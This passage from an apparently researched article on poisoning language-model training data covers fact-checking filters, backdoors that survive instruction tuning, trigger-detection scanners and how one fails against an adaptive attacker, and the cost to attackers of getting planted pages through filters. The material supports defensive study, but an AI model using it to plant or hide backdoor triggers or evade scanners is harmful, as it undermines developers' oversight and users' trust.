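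The models had the most trouble detecting errors that depend on the whole document. No model flagged misuse of a real command in more than 28.6 percent of the documents, while the human annotators flagged it in 40.4 percent. The models came closer to the human labels on false facts and nonexistent commands, which a reader can often spot in a single line.

The published figures imply that Kimi-K2 flagged about 79 percent of the defective documents and 18 percent of the others. If it did equally well on the web, a developer who deleted every flagged page would lose nearly a fifth of the good text, and the attacker would have to plant about five times as many pages to get the same number through. Human reviewers couldn't sort the good pages from the planted ones, because there would be too many to read. In a pool of a million pages with 100 planted ones, the model would flag about 79 planted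 pages and 180,000 others.

These rates may not hold for ordinary web pages, because even the defect-free documents came from Poison Fountain. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026, and a stronger one might do better at a higher cost per page.

Even a perfect fact checker needs a source to check claims against. It can use an encyclopedia to check which way a rip saw cuts, but there may be no independent source on whether a small firm's saws rust. If the developer keeps claims that nobody can verify, the Tarvel claim passes, but removing them would also remove much local news, personal experience and new research.

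### What later training removes

Later training might undo what planted text taught a model. Instruction tuning removed most of the company preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models.

The evidence on backdoors is mixed. Training on German questions with English answers nearly removed the language-switching backdoor studied by Souly and colleagues. It also worked on a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo, which switched to German less than 30 percent of the time after at least 100 of these examples. But the examples discouraged exactly what the backdoor produced, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples that well.

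Hu and colleagues instead used general-purpose training data that included examples of safe answers, and their file-path backdoor survived. The 4-billion-parameter agent's 32-attempt success rate barely changed, from 92.0 percent after instruction tuning to 91.3 percent after the second round of training and 92.7 percent after the third.

The success rate was low before instruction tuning because the model had not yet learned the conversation format, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model might have missed the backdoor.

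Larger models kept more of this backdoor, whereas in Graf and colleagues' experiments larger models kept less of the preference. The trigger may explain the difference, because clean data rarely contradicts behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, but neither study tested this.

### Tests for backdoors

Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal a backdoor like Hu and colleagues', so researchers have tried to find the trigger by examining the model itself.

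Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It prompts the model with special markers from its chat format, because backdoored models tend to respond with fragments of the text that poisoned them. The scanner then picks suspicious strings from the output and measures how the model reacts to each. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input affects the next word, and a real trigger dominates it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. A real trigger also makes the output much more predictable. Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string.

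According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose triggers produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that had learned to write insecure code, where the output varies more.

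Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether a model will leak its trigger. The trigger in this test was obsessive talk about Harry Potter instead of a fixed string. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. Leaks may also be rarer if the poison was only a few hundred pages in a huge pretraining corpus.

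A developer can also search the weights for backdoors without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks every token in the vocabulary with a statistic for how likely it is to belong to a trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. When the attacker knew about the method and changed how the model was trained, the method found none of 16 backdoors.

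That failure matters less for planted web text, because someone who posts pages can't control how the developer trains the model. But Khilar tested backdoors introduced during fine-tuning, and those introduced during pretraining may leave different traces.

Monitoring a model's internal activity while it runs could detect a trigger when someone enters it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a trigger. The researchers found internal features that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Switching off some features suppressed the backdoor, though the features that detected the trigger didn't always control the behaviour. A developer would have to find the right features without knowing the triggers, which the researchers already knew.

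None of these methods would detect the Tarvel claim, which has no trigger. A developer could ask the model about it, but only after suspecting that someone had planted a claim about Tarvel. Graf and colleagues could measure a preference for Citroën over Renault because they had planted it themselves.

### What if developers filter less?

Most of these defences would run alongside the existing filters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a May 2026 paper by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto of Stanford University, raises the possibility that developers will eventually drop quality filters. It argues that with enough computing power, "the best data filter is no data filter".

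Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it, the strictest with DCLM's full pipeline. They trained models of several sizes on each, often repeating the data many times, and measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner datasets. Most of the filters helped the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, at every training length tested. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions.

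Adding documents made of random letters to the sample hurt small models, but the harm shrank as the models grew. Adding real pages with their words in random order even helped a 330-million-parameter model after enough training, perhaps because words like "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

Larger pools need much more computation before unfiltered text outperforms filtered text. Extrapolating from pools of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that a pool of 240 trillion tokens would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. They expect filtering to remain important while computing power is scarce, so the result doesn't give developers a reason to abandon filters now.

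It also provides little evidence about deliberate poisoning, which the experiments did not include. Unlike the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, the random documents had no trigger and did not train the model to behave in any consistent way. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process bad data in components that don't interfere with its handling of good data. If so, a model could perform well on ordinary text and still have a backdoor, as Hu and colleagues observed.

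Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to cause harm. They write that a model that trains on enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France will learn the wrong capital, but they argue that such pages are rare in Common Crawl. For a sample of astronomy questions, a keyword search found an average of 2.03 documents that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. But the crawls date from before 2023 and reflect what people happened to write, while an attacker can choose a subject on which few pages exist.

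In a simple model in the paper's appendix, a filter changes the odds that a trained model answers wrongly in the same way that it changes the odds of false pages in the earlier formula. Suppose only 10 percent of the text about Tarvel's saws is true, so the odds of a wrong answer are 9 to 1. A filter that judges only style leaves those odds unchanged. A fact checker with the error rates calculated for Kimi-K2 keeps 21 percent of the false text and 82 percent of the true text, which lowers the odds to about 2.3 to 1 and raises the chance of a right answer from 10 to 30 percent. By this measure, a developer who drops a style filter loses no protection against well-written false claims.

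The loss is larger for attacks that depend on the number of planted pages. If fluent planted pages survive DCLM's pipeline at the same 2.1 percent rate as raw text, dropping the filters would let through 48 times as many. The difference could be far greater for gibberish, because an attacker would then need only 250 crawled pages instead of the 2.5 million in the earlier example. So a developer who no longer needs quality filters to improve benchmark scores might still want one that removes gibberish.
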